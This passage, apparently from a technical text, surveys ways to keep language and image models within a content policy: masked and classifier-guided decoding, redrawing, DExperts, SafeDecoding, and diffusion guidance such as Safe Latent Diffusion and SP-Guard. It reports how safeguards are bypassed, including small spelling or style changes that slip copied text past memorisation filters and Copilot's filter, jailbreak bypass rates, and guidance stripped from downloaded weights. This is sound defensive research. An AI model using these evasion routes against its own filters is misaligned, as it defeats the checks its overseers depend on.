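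The automaton can easily enforce a ban on particular strings by entering a dead state whenever one of them is complete. It reads characters, so it catches a banned word even if the model builds the word from two tokens. Developers can also restrict a model to a fixed list of answers, a valid database query or a form with set fields. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) call such rules "prefix-checkable", meaning that a system can always satisfy them by never choosing a word that immediately breaks the rule.

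The rule "no dangerous advice" can't be checked from only the words written so far, because whether a sentence is dangerous depends on its meaning, which may depend on words still to come. A sentence that begins by mentioning bleach and ammonia may end as a warning never to mix them. Banning the chemicals' names would block that warning and miss dangerous advice that used other names. No list of banned wordings can cover every dangerous instruction without also blocking harmless text, so a developer needs a classifier that estimates what the text means. Because the classifier makes mistakes, it can't guarantee that the output follows the policy.

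### Preventing verbatim copying

Even a rule that is enforced perfectly can fail to achieve its purpose. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, which may contain private information or copyrighted work. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduces a defence called MemFree decoding. When the model proposes a token, the system joins it to the tokens just before it and checks whether the resulting sequence, ten tokens long in the paper's tests, appears in a stored list of sequences from the training data. If it does, the system sets the token's probability to zero and draws another.

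MemFree stores its list as a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that always recognises a stored sequence but occasionally reports a match for one it does not contain. MemFree therefore blocks every listed sequence and, rarely, an unlisted one. For the Pile, a public training set of about 800 gigabytes, a filter of repeated sequences took up 1.6 gigabytes, compared with 40.5 for a filter of all sequences. The smaller filter covers the repeated text that models are most likely to memorise.

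Ippolito and colleagues tested MemFree on GPT-Neo models with up to 6 billion weights. Where the models would otherwise have copied passages, MemFree made the output much less similar to the originals, and it changed other output little. But some output was still nearly identical to the training text. The models made spelling mistakes, changed the punctuation or spacing, or wrote "&" for "and". Each change broke the match, so the copying could continue. In some failures, MemFree had altered only about one token in ten.

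The researchers found the same weakness in GitHub's Copilot, a coding assistant with an optional filter that blocked suggestions overlapping with public code by about 150 characters. Changing the prompt's style, for example by using French variable names, was enough to get memorised code past the filter. Undefended models reproduced up to twice as much training text by the researchers' measure of near-copying as by a count of exact copies. This measure is rough because they chose its threshold by looking at examples.

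### Why masking distorts the model's choices

Masking restricts only the next token and does not change the words already written. Suppose a model begins its answer with token A with probability 0.9 and with token C with probability 0.1. Only 1% of the continuations it would write after A are permitted, compared with all of those after C. Masking does not exclude A, because some permitted answers begin with it. The model therefore still begins 90% of its answers with A, and the mask then forces each of them into the permitted 1%.

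A developer could instead let the model write freely, discard any forbidden answer and draw again, a method called rejection sampling. The chance that a free draw is permitted is

$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.109.$$

Permitted answers that begin with A contribute only 0.009 of this total, so they make up $0.009/0.109$, or about 8%, of the delivered answers. The system needs about 9 draws ($1/0.109$) on average per delivered answer.

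If the check is accurate, redrawing an answer until one passes removes the forbidden answers and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Kim and colleagues call the resulting distribution the gold model, and show that it is closer to the original model than any other distribution that always satisfies the constraint.

The difference matters for safety. Suppose the request is dangerous, A is "Sure" and C is "Sorry". Redrawing would usually produce a refusal. Masking would start nine answers in ten with "Sure" and then rule out nearly everything the model was likely to write next. The remaining options may be awkward, or may include a slight variant of the forbidden text that the rule doesn't catch, like the "&" in a copied passage.

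Park, Wang and colleagues identified this distortion in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024). In *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), Özgü, Wu and colleagues adapt an example from the earlier group in which a model writes five binary digits at random. The rule allows 00000 and any string that starts with 1. Each of the 17 valid strings should have a probability of 1/17, but masking produces 00000 half the time.

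### Steering with a forecast

A system can also reach the gold distribution in a single pass if it can forecast, for each candidate token, whether the finished answer will be permitted. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \text{permitted}) = \frac{P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; P(\text{permitted} \mid x_{\le t})}{P(\text{permitted} \mid x_{<t})}.$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so

$$P(\text{next} \mid \text{permitted}) \propto P(\text{next}) \times P(\text{permitted} \mid \text{prefix}),$$

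where the prefix includes the candidate token. This is classifier-guided decoding. The language model supplies the first factor and a classifier estimates the second. In the example, A gets a weight of $0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.009$ and C gets $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$. After rescaling, A has a probability of about 8%, the same as with redrawing.

The two methods agree on whole answers as well. If we multiply the first equation over all the steps of an answer $x$, each denominator cancels the forecast from the step before. What remains is

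$$\frac{P(x)\,\mathbb{1}[x \text{ is permitted}]}{P(\text{permitted})},$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a permitted answer and 0 for a forbidden one. This is exactly the distribution that redrawing gives.

Steering and redrawing therefore have the same ideal result, but they differ in how much computation they need and which errors they tend to make. Redrawing may require generating many complete answers, but its classifier only has to judge finished text. Steering generates one answer, but its classifier has to judge unfinished text for every candidate token. If the classifier estimated the permitted share after A at 5% instead of the correct 1%, almost a third of answers would begin with A. Masking is in effect a very crude forecast that gives full weight to any beginning that could still lead to a valid text, however unlikely it is to do so.

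| Method in the example | Answers that begin with A | Answers written per answer delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 90% | 1 |
| Redrawing | 8% | about 9 |
| Steering, exact forecast | 8% | 1 |
| Steering, forecast of 5% after A | 31% | 1 |

An exact forecast sometimes can't be computed efficiently. Kim and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP, there are models and rules for which no efficient token-by-token model matches the gold distribution. P ≠ NP is the widely believed conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. In their proof, the model writes a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and the rule accepts only correct solutions. An efficient token-by-token model of the gold distribution would give some probability to every solvable puzzle and none to the rest, so its probabilities could be used to tell quickly which puzzles are solvable.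 The result concerns the worst case, and good approximations may still exist for ordinary policies.

### Better forecasts for formal rules

Much of the work on forecasting concerns grammars, where a program can check the finished text without error. Park, Wang and colleagues proposed ASAp, which starts as rejection sampling but records every invalid output and lowers the probability of the beginnings that led to it. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that this works well if a few common errors account for most failures. If there are many possible errors, ASAp has to find them one by one and becomes about as slow as rejection sampling.

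Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) give an example of this difficulty in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, to write test scripts for a database program that followed a strict grammar. Only 2 of 500 unconstrained attempts were valid. After 100 samples, ASAp's outputs were further from the gold distribution than those of plain masking.

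Their own method starts with a masked answer, cuts it at some point and rewrites the rest under the same mask. It then accepts or rejects the new version based on how probable each version is under the model and how likely the procedure was to propose it. Every version obeys the grammar, and the distribution approaches the gold one with more rounds. The researchers measured the remaining gap by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Ten rounds reduced the divergence by an average factor of 2.1 to 5.1 relative to masking, depending on where the method made its cuts. The simplest variant, which rewrote the whole answer each time, did best.

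Özgü and colleagues learn the forecast in advance. For each grammar, they collect 1,000 unconstrained outputs and record whether each finished output is valid. They also record the state of the parser, the program that tracks the text's grammatical structure, at every token. A small model then learns to predict validity from the parser's state and the candidate token, and the system multiplies the masked probabilities by these predictions. A wrong prediction can distort the output but cannot make it invalid, because the mask still applies.

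On 14 grammars, this reduced the divergence, on average, to between a fifth and a quarter of masking's. The faster version took 2.5 seconds per answer, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. It may be faster than masking because it avoids beginnings that force a long completion. The results were less consistent on four database queries, and masking remained closest to the gold distribution on one of them.

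A developer can also train the generator to work well under the mask, as *GrammarRL* (2026) does with reinforcement learning. On one of its tasks, the trained model scored up to 0.559 in a single pass, while greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable allowed token, had scored 0.339. Methods that drew ten samples did not meaningfully improve on greedy decoding. These advances all rely on a parser to summarise what can still follow, and no such parser exists for a policy about meaning.

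### Making redrawing cheaper

Redrawing works for any policy that a classifier can judge, but it is expensive if the model rarely complies. Kim and colleagues first fine-tune the model to imitate the gold distribution, and then redraw from the tuned model until an answer passes. Write $g$ for the gold distribution, $a'$ for the tuned model, $g'$ for the answers finally delivered and $AR$ for the share of draws that pass. They prove that

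$$\mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, a') = \mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, g') - \log AR.$$

The first term on the right measures how distorted the delivered answers are, and the second grows with the number of wasted draws. Neither can be negative, so training that makes the left side small keeps both small. In the example with A and C, an untuned model gives no distortion, so the left side equals the second term, $-\log 0.109$, or about 2.2.

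In one experiment, the 30-token text had to contain the word "amazing". Google's Gemma-2B met this requirement in 0.23% of draws and the tuned model in 41.6%, so the average number of draws needed to get a passing text fell from 435 to between two and three. In another experiment, GPT-2 had to continue a gloomy story opening to a very positive ending, and tuning raised the pass rate from 0.5% to 30.6%. Asking for the required content in the prompt also raised the pass rate, but the texts became less varied, and "amazing" tended to appear near the start.

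Both experiments require content that the model rarely writes, whereas a safety policy usually forbids content that is rare in ordinary use. On ordinary requests, the first draw would therefore nearly always pass, and redrawing would add little computation. The difficult case is an adversarial request for which the policy forbids most of the model's answers.

In that case, redrawing also magnifies the classifier's mistakes, because every new draw is another chance for one. Suppose, in the example with A and C, that the classifier misses 5% of forbidden answers and passes every permitted one. If the system withholds whatever fails, $0.891 \times 0.05$, or about 4.5%, of requests end in forbidden output. If it redraws until something passes, forbidden answers make up $0.045/(0.045 + 0.109)$, or about 29%, of what it delivers. Steering toward answers that the same classifier would pass leads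 to the same 29%. A developer can reduce the risk by allowing only a few redraws and then refusing. Kim and colleagues suggest using their method against jailbreaks, but acknowledge that it can still deliver undesirable output if the filter does not capture the real requirement.

### Steering toward a meaning

Yang and Klein's FUDGE directly applies the Bayes formula. It takes texts with a known label, such as formal or informal, cuts each one at every position, and trains a classifier to predict the label of the whole text from the part before the cut. During generation, the classifier scores the 200 most probable next tokens, and FUDGE multiplies these scores by the language model's probabilities.

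The forecast lets FUDGE prepare for a requirement several words ahead. In one test, GPT-2 Medium had to complete Shakespeare's couplets with a line that rhymed, had the right metre and ended a sentence. One line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. "Clear" was already possible after seven syllables, but FUDGE chose "pretty" first so that "clear" came at the end. FUDGE met all three requirements for 44% of 154 couplets, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and none for the original model. The text became less fluent. Its perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under another language model, rose from 44 to 71.

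FUDGE does not guarantee that the text will follow a rule, because its classifier only approximates the true forecast and the system considers only 200 candidates. Yang and Klein also acknowledge that people can misuse control over a model's output to produce harmful text.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, replace the classifier with two small language models. They train an expert $P^+$ on harmless comments and an anti-expert $P^-$ on toxic ones, and draw each token from

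$$\tilde{P}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \left( \frac{P^+(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{P^-(x_t \mid x_{<t})} \right)^{\alpha}.$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. At the paper's value of 2, a word that is twice as probable under the anti-expert as under the expert loses three quarters of its weight.

Liu and colleagues generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. DExperts reduced the chance of at least one toxic continuation from 52.0% with plain GPT-2 to 12.8%, while perplexity rose from 25 to 32. GeDi, an earlier steering method, reached 21.7% with a perplexity of 60. DExperts also worked on a version of GPT-3 that the researchers could access only through OpenAI's interface. These toxicity figures came from an automatic classifier. Human raters saw a smaller difference, judging DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the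 reverse. Because the prompts were harmless, the test measured accidental toxicity, not resistance to attack.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, applied similar steering to jailbreaks. They noticed that words such as "Sorry" often remain among the most probable first tokens even when a jailbreak succeeds. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on its own refusals of 36 harmful requests, and combined the original model $\theta$ with this safer copy $\theta'$:

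$$P_n(x \mid x_{<n}) = p_\theta(x \mid x_{<n}) + \alpha\big(p_{\theta'}(x \mid x_{<n}) - p_\theta(x \mid x_{<n})\big).$$

The system considers only tokens that rank highly in both the original model and a safer copy of it. It combines the two models' probabilities for those tokens and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With $\alpha = 0$ it uses the original model's probabilities, with $\alpha = 1$ it uses the safer copy's, and larger values exaggerate the difference between the two. On a harmless request, the models usually agree, so little changes.

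SafeDecoding outperformed six other defences against six kinds of jailbreak on five open models from 2023. It steers only the first few tokens, because steering the whole answer would be slower and could make the model too cautious. It therefore reinforces refusals in the opening words, where Qi and colleagues found that safety training was already concentrated. SafeDecoding does nothing to stop an answer that begins acceptably and becomes harmful later.

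### Adjusting the request while the system runs

Before a language model processes a prompt, it converts each token into a vector called an embedding. In *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) use a classifier's assessments of complete answers to make small changes to these vectors. This changes how the model interprets the request without altering the model or the user's words.

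Let $X$ be the prompt's embeddings and $\Phi(X)$ the harmfulness of the resulting answer, which is the highest score that OpenAI's moderation classifier gives it in any of 13 categories. The system adds random noise $U_i$ to the embeddings, generates an answer from each noisy version and estimates which direction reduces harm:

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\Phi(X + \mu U_i) - \Phi(X)}{\mu}\, U_i.$$

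Here $N$ is the number of noisy versions and $\mu$ is the size of the noise. The system moves the embeddings in small steps against $g$ until the harm score is below 0.1 or it has taken ten steps. It also keeps the new embeddings close to the originals, and each one was still nearest to its original token.

Saglam and Kalogerias tested five models with between 1 and 20 billion weights on 2,000 jailbreak prompts and 400 plain harmful requests. The method eliminated nearly all the answers that the classifier had flagged, usually within two steps. It did not raise the harm scores of answers to 210 harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks.

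The same classifier guided the search and scored the results, so the test cannot detect harmful answers that the classifier misses. Low harm scores on harmless prompts are also weak evidence that the answers are still useful. The method needs several complete answers for each step, so the amount of computation is closer to that of redrawing than to that of steering one token at a time. The answers in the tests were only 128 tokens long, and longer ones would require more computation at every step.

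## How is an image model steered away from forbidden content?

Developers can steer a diffusion model away from forbidden content with guidance, which shifts the model's noise estimate at each step. They can't exclude forbidden tokens, because a diffusion model has no list of tokens to choose from. They first used guidance to make pictures match their prompts, and most safety methods of this kind are variations on the same formula.

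### Classifier-free guidance and negative prompts

Classifier-free guidance runs the noise predictor twice at each step, once with the user's prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t) + s_g\,\big[\epsilon(z_t,c_p) - \epsilon(z_t)\big].$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy array at step $t$, $c_p$ is the prompt in vector form, and $\epsilon(z_t)$ is the prediction without a prompt. The term in brackets is the change that the prompt makes, and the guidance scale $s_g$ multiplies it. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023) gives the scale's usual range as 0 to 20. If one number in the prediction is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, a scale of 5 gives $0.2 + 5 \times 0.3 = 1.7$. One network can make both predictions because its developers leave out the text for a random share of the training pictures.

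An older technique, classifier guidance, uses a separate classifier. *SafeCFG* (2024) gives the formula as

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t) - \omega\,\sigma_t \nabla_{z_t} \log p_\psi(c \mid z_t),$$

where $p_\psi(c \mid z_t)$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the picture belongs to category $c$. The gradient $\nabla$ points in the direction that raises this probability fastest, $\sigma_t$ depends on the noise level, and $\omega$ sets the strength. If $c$ means "permitted", each step moves the picture toward something the classifier would pass. The formula rests on the same use of Bayes' rule as classifier-guided decoding in language models, except that taking logarithms turns the product of probabilities into a sum. OpenAI used classifier guidance in DALL·E 3, its 2023 image model, to reduce racy images that users had not requested. This was an early use of guidance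 for safety in a commercial service.

Classifier-free guidance can also work against a concept, if the developer describes the concept in words. In negative prompting, the prediction for that description, $c_S$, replaces the prediction without a prompt:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t,c_S) + s_g\,\big[\epsilon(z_t,c_p) - \epsilon(z_t,c_S)\big].$$

Each step then moves toward the prompt and away from the description. This is easy to implement, but the developer has little control over how much the picture changes. *SafeCFG* points out that negative guidance acts equally strongly on harmless and undesired concepts, which lowers the quality of harmless pictures. Users also rely on negative prompts for their own purposes, and Schramowski and colleagues note that users would lose this tool if the developer used it for safety.

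### When Safe Latent Diffusion intervenes

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) keeps the prediction without a prompt and subtracts a separate safety term $\gamma$:

$$\bar{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t) + s_g\,\big[\epsilon(z_t,c_p) - \epsilon(z_t) - \gamma\big], \qquad \gamma = \mu\,\big[\epsilon(z_t,c_S) - \epsilon(z_t)\big].$$

The default description $c_S$ is a list of 20 terms, including "hate", "nudity", "blood" and "drug use". The weight $\mu$ determines where the safety term acts. For each number in the array, let $d = \epsilon(z_t,c_p) - \epsilon(z_t,c_S)$ be the difference between the prediction for the prompt and the prediction for the forbidden concept. Then

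$$\mu = \begin{cases} \min(1,\ s_S\,|d|) & \text{if } d < \lambda, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ is the threshold and $s_S$ is the safety scale. The cap of 1 prevents visible artefacts.

Real arrays contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the effect. Suppose the prediction is $(0, 0)$ without a prompt, $(0.4, 0.6)$ for the user's prompt and $(0.5, 0.1)$ for the forbidden concept. With $s_g = 5$, ordinary guidance gives $(2, 3)$. SLD's medium setting has $\lambda = 0.01$ and $s_S = 1{,}000$. The differences are $d = (-0.1, 0.5)$, so only the first number is below the threshold. Its weight would be 100, which the cap reduces to 1. The safety term is therefore $(0.5, 0)$, and the step becomes

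$$5 \times (0.4 - 0.5,\ 0.6 - 0) = (-0.5,\ 3).$$

The first number, where the prompt resembled the concept, has changed sign, and the second is unchanged. SLD's maximum setting raises the threshold to 1. Both differences are then below the threshold, and the result is $(-0.5, 2.5)$, so the correction also affects the part of the picture that had little to do with the concept.

Because $d$ can be positive or negative, the rule tests resemblance only roughly. If the prompt's first number were $-0.4$, pointing away from the concept, $d$ would be $-0.9$ and the safety term would still switch on. If it were 0.6, further toward the concept than the description itself, $d$ would be 0.1 and the term would stay off. Yu and Moon (2025), in *SP-Guard*, criticise the rule for increasing the weight as the two predictions move apart, although a close match is more worrying. At the medium setting, this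 matters only for differences smaller than 0.001, because the weight reaches its cap for any larger difference.

SLD can also wait before it intervenes. During a warm-up period, the system computes the safety term but does not apply it, which leaves the overall composition intact. A momentum term then strengthens corrections that persist from step to step:

$$\gamma_t = \mu\,\big[\epsilon(z_t,c_S) - \epsilon(z_t)\big] + s_m \nu_t, \qquad \nu_{t+1} = \beta_m \nu_t + (1-\beta_m)\,\gamma_t.$$

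The running average $\nu$ starts at zero and builds up even during the warm-up. With the medium values, $s_m = 0.3$ and $\beta_m = 0.4$, a correction that would otherwise be 0.5 at every step climbs to about 0.71. The larger correction helps remove unwanted content that already fills much of the picture when the warm-up ends.

### How much Safe Latent Diffusion removes

To test SLD, Schramowski and colleagues assembled I2P (inappropriate image prompts), a set of 4,703 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion. They found the prompts by searching Lexica, an online gallery of generated images, for 26 phrases related to hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Few of the prompts are openly offensive (a text classifier rated only 1.5% of them toxic), so a filter that looked for bad words would miss most of them.

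The researchers generated ten images per prompt and scored them with two classifiers. Q16 detects many kinds of inappropriate content, and NudeNet detects nudity, though they counted only exposed genitalia. They classed an image as inappropriate if either classifier flagged it. They also measured FID on ordinary prompts. FID is a statistical distance between generated images and real photographs, so lower is better.

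| Setting | Warm-up steps | Safety scale | Threshold | Inappropriate images | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety term | – | – | – | 39% | 14.4 |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 29% | 15.8 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 19% | 16.9 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 13% | 18.3 |
| Maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1 | 9% | 18.8 |

A negative prompt with the same list of terms reached 18%, about the same as the medium setting. The weak setting could remove superficial blood splatters but often left nudity in oil paintings. Where the medium setting added a bikini, the stronger ones tended to add something more like a dress.

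Q16 also flags some harmless pictures. The researchers estimate that it does so about as often as it flags pictures made under the maximum setting, so many of the remaining 9% may be harmless. They conclude that SLD does not reduce image quality, because about 63% of people in a user study rated its pictures as good as or better than the originals. This is weak evidence, since ties counted in SLD's favour.

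In a later test, Yu and Moon found a greater loss of image quality. They averaged four safety classifiers and obtained a similar reduction on I2P, from 25.2% to 10.0% at the maximum setting, but FID rose from 19.4 to 33.9. On Ring-A-Bell, a set of adversarial prompts, a third of the images were still unsafe.

### Guidance compared with filtered training data

Brack and colleagues compared guidance with the filtering of sexual material from Stable Diffusion 2.0's training data, as part of a test of 11 models and more than 1.5 million images. Besides negative prompts, they used SEGA, a method that adds a separate guidance term, as SLD does, and tries to keep other changes small. These are the shares of images with inappropriate content on I2P's sexual prompts:

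| Model | No guidance | Negative prompt | SEGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unfiltered data | 29% | 9% | 5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, strictly filtered | 23% | 6% | 4% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, less strictly filtered | 22% | 5% | 3% |

Filtering reduced sexual content only slightly, while guidance on the unfiltered model removed most of it. Filtering may have had little effect because it did not extend to the text encoder, which other developers had already trained. It appears to work better on more explicit requests. In their tests of PromptGuard, Yuan and colleagues found that, for sexually explicit prompts, 71% of version 1.4's images contained unsafe content, compared with 46% of version 2.1's. For violent prompts, the newer model did slightly worse, at 34% compared with 30%.

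Brack and colleagues argue that a model should be trained on inappropriate material so that it learns what to avoid. Their figures give this only limited support. SEGA removed more than four fifths of the sexual images from the output of all three models, so filtering the training data to this degree did not make guidance less effective. A model trained on no such material might respond differently, but all three had been trained on enough to produce it.

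### Adjusting guidance to the prompt

SLD applies the same settings to every request, so a setting that is strong enough for one prompt may be too weak for another. Yu and Moon's method, SP-Guard, first estimates how dangerous the prompt is. Write $\Delta_p$ for the change that the prompt makes to the noise prediction and $\Delta_{s_j}$ for the change that forbidden concept $s_j$ makes. SP-Guard averages the cosine similarity between the two over the first ten of 50 steps and takes the highest average as the risk score:

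$$P = \max_j \frac{1}{10}\sum_{\text{first 10 steps}} \cos(\Delta_p, \Delta_{s_j}).$$

The strength of guidance in the later steps is proportional to this score, and a negative score turns guidance off. The strength falls again toward the end, when the model is mostly filling in details. SP-Guard also uses a mask to restrict the correction to the tenth of the array where the forbidden concepts have the largest effect. In a picture of a naked person in a garden, the mask should cover the body but not the garden.

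Yu and Moon compared the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. LPIPS measures how different a picture looks from the one the model would have produced without guidance, so a low value means that guidance changed the picture less.

| Measure | No guidance | SLD strong | SLD maximum | SP-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe images, I2P | 25.2% | 11.6% | 10.0% | 11.2% |
| Unsafe images, Ring-A-Bell | 78.5% | 52.7% | 33.8% | 25.5% |
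| Unsafe images, MMA-Diffusion | 67.3% | 52.2% | 41.9% | 48.6% |
| LPIPS, I2P | – | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| FID, ordinary prompts | 19.4 | 25.8 | 33.9 | 20.8 |

SP-Guard therefore offers roughly the safety of SLD's strongest settings with much less damage to images. It is not safer on every test, and nearly half the images it generated for MMA-Diffusion, another adversarial set, were still unsafe.

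PromptGuard appends four trained vectors to every user's prompt and leaves the denoising formula unchanged. Each vector acts like an invisible extra word and targets one category of content: sexual, violent, political or disturbing. Yuan and colleagues train each vector on unsafe pictures paired with edited versions in which only the unsafe part has changed. Training adjusts the vector so that the noise predictions move toward the safe version, while a second objective preserves pictures for harmless prompts.

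On natural-language prompts in these categories, PromptGuard cut the average share of unsafe images from 39.2% to 5.8%, compared with 22.9% for SLD's maximum setting. Political content was the hardest to suppress, at 12.2%. PromptGuard took 1.39 seconds per image, almost the same as the unprotected model, while SLD took about seven. SLD makes three noise predictions per step instead of the two in ordinary guidance, which should add only about half to the time. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from the software. PromptGuard's disadvantage is that adding a category requires new training data, while SLD needs only a few more words.

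*Keep It CALM* (Park, Lee and Shim, 2026) helps explain why a fixed correction is unsatisfactory. The paper examined how text encoders represent seven categories of unsafe content and found that the categories had no more in common with one another than unrelated harmless topics did. A correction based on a few directions therefore misses many kinds of harm. A broader one also distorts harmless subjects close to harmful ones, such as medical emergencies and combat sports. A simple classifier trained to separate unsafe terms from ordinary ones wrongly flagged 27% of these neighbouring subjects, compared with 3.4% of other harmless terms.

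A method called CALM stores pairs of matching unsafe and harmless phrases. It compares the prompt with both sides of each pair and selects up to three categories in which the prompt is closer to the unsafe side. It then moves only the offending words' vectors toward the harmless side and makes a similar correction to the noise during the first 30% of generation steps. If no category matches, generation proceeds unchanged.

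*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) describes a controller that makes the decision at every step instead. It compares the evidence of unsafe content with the parts of the prompt worth preserving, then applies a strong correction, a gentler one, or none beyond the existing safeguard. Adding the controller to SLD on Stable Diffusion 1.4 cut the bypass rate on Ring-A-Bell from 48.1% to 8.9%. However, Park and colleagues measured a bypass rate of 64.6% for SLD alone on the same model and benchmark, so the two papers' figures are not directly comparable.

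### Newer kinds of image model

Much of this research still uses the four-year-old Stable Diffusion 1.4. Park and colleagues also tested newer models, including several built on transformers, the type of network used in language models. The table gives bypass rates for Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts. The SAFREE method removes the part of the prompt's vectors associated with a list of toxic concepts.

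| Model | No safeguard | SLD | SAFREE | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 79.7% | 64.6% | 27.8% | 7.6% |
| SDXL | 69.6% | 70.9% | 30.4% | 24.1% |
| FLUX.1 | 73.4% | 64.6% | 72.2% | 43.0% |
| SANA1.5 | 39.2% | 38.0% | 27.8% | 16.5% |
| OmniGen2 | 62.0% | 55.7% | 32.9% | 19.0% |

SLD barely helps on the newer models. The apparent increase on SDXL is only one picture in a set of 79 prompts. CALM does better on every model but still lets through more than 40% of the attempts on FLUX.1.

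Choi and Yoon (2026), in *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing*, give two reasons why models such as FLUX are hard to steer. First, older text encoders tie much of a prompt's meaning to individual words, while newer ones spread it over the whole sentence, so a method like SAFREE has no single vector to correct. Second, FLUX uses flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity (the direction and speed of travel between noise and picture). The paths are nearly straight, so a model may need only four or eight steps where Stable Diffusion 1.4 typically takes 50. That is too few for guidance that relies on many small nudges, and larger nudges spoil the picture.

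Choi and Yoon return to a separate classifier. At time $t$, which runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the finished picture, their method VESFlow predicts the finished picture $\bar{x}$ and asks a classifier for the probability $g(\bar{x})$ that it is unsafe. It then adds to the velocity a multiple of

$$\Delta v = \frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{\nabla g(\bar{x})}{1-g(\bar{x})}.$$

The model's velocity points from picture to noise and generation follows it backward, so adding this term makes the picture less likely to be unsafe. The second fraction strengthens the correction for dangerous pictures. For the same gradient, its denominator doubles the correction when $g$ is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten when $g$ is 0.9. The first fraction is 9 at $t = 0.9$ and 1 at $t = 0.5$, which concentrates the correction in the early steps. Choi and Yoon cap this fraction because it becomes infinite at the start.

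On a four-step model, VESFlow cut the bypass rate for Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts from 70.9% to 15.2% with almost no change in the quality of ordinary pictures. On an eight-step version of FLUX, the rate fell from 64.6% to 26.6%, but only to 58.2% when the method skipped the first step. A long warm-up like SLD's is therefore unsuitable for these models. Violence was harder to suppress, with a bypass rate of 49.6% on the four-step model. The classifier more than doubled the time per image on the eight-step model, although a quick check of the prompt lets most harmless requests avoid this delay.

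Another method for flow-matching models needs no classifier. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) takes the difference between the velocities for a forbidden concept and for a safe alternative, and uses it to remove the forbidden part. In Choi and Yoon's comparison on FLUX, this nearly matched VESFlow against nudity and did better against violence (17.6% versus 42.8%). But at that strength it also removed more of the requested content.

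Han, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *VCE*, adapted SLD to LlamaGen, an autoregressive image model in which each token covers a small patch of the picture, and generated images from the I2P prompts. NudeNet detected 269 exposed body parts without a safeguard and 233 with SLD. Han and colleagues suggest that the reduction was small because a correction to one patch carries too little information about the whole picture. Their own method, which fine-tunes the model on pairs of safe and unsafe images, reduced the count to 46.

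Another method, which edits the network's internal representations during generation, reached 47, so steering an autoregressive model is possible. However, it performed badly at removing objects such as cars and dogs. Methods that retrain diffusion models do not transfer easily to autoregressive models either. *Obliviate* (2026) reports that applying concept erasure directly to these models is ineffective, and proposes a version designed for them.

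### Dependence on the model and on whoever runs it

SLD and negative prompts depend on how the model represents the concept they steer away from. If the model does not connect a symbol with hatred, the word "hate" in the safety description will not remove that symbol. Better language understanding helps, as Brack and colleagues found when they tested SEGA on MultiFusion, which has the same image generator as Stable Diffusion 1.4 but a stronger text encoder. SEGA reduced the share of inappropriate images across all I2P categories to 4% on MultiFusion, compared with 12% on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

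The model's associations can also be biased. When Schramowski and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a "body" from each of 50 countries, more than 75% of the images for Japan contained explicit nudity, compared with an average of 35%. SLD's strong setting lowered the figure for Japan to 12% and the average to about 9%. Countries with more nudity before guidance still tended to have more afterward, so SLD reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. VESFlow relies on a classifier instead of the model's own concept of nudity, but a classifier for nudity cannot suppress violence.

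Guidance is also easier to remove than concept erasure, because it leaves the weights unchanged. SLD, SP-Guard and VESFlow are extra calculations in the software that runs the model, and PromptGuard is a few extra vectors in the prompt. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without them. Schramowski and colleagues found that Lexica's own image generator already produced pictures that Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker would have withheld. They also warn that others could reverse SLD to produce inappropriate images or use it for censorship, and urge anyone who deploys it to disclose which content it suppresses.

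## How do filters judge a finished output?

An output filter gives each finished text or picture a score and withholds any that score above a threshold.

### From a list of categories to a score

A filter's developer first needs a taxonomy, which lists the kinds of content the policy forbids, and guidelines for deciding what violates the policy within each kind. Meta's Llama Guard, an early filter built on a language model, had six categories, such as "Sexual Content" and "Criminal Planning". The paper *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the guidelines for each. For example, when a user expresses an intention to harm themselves, any reply that does not link to health resources is a violation, even if it is supportive.

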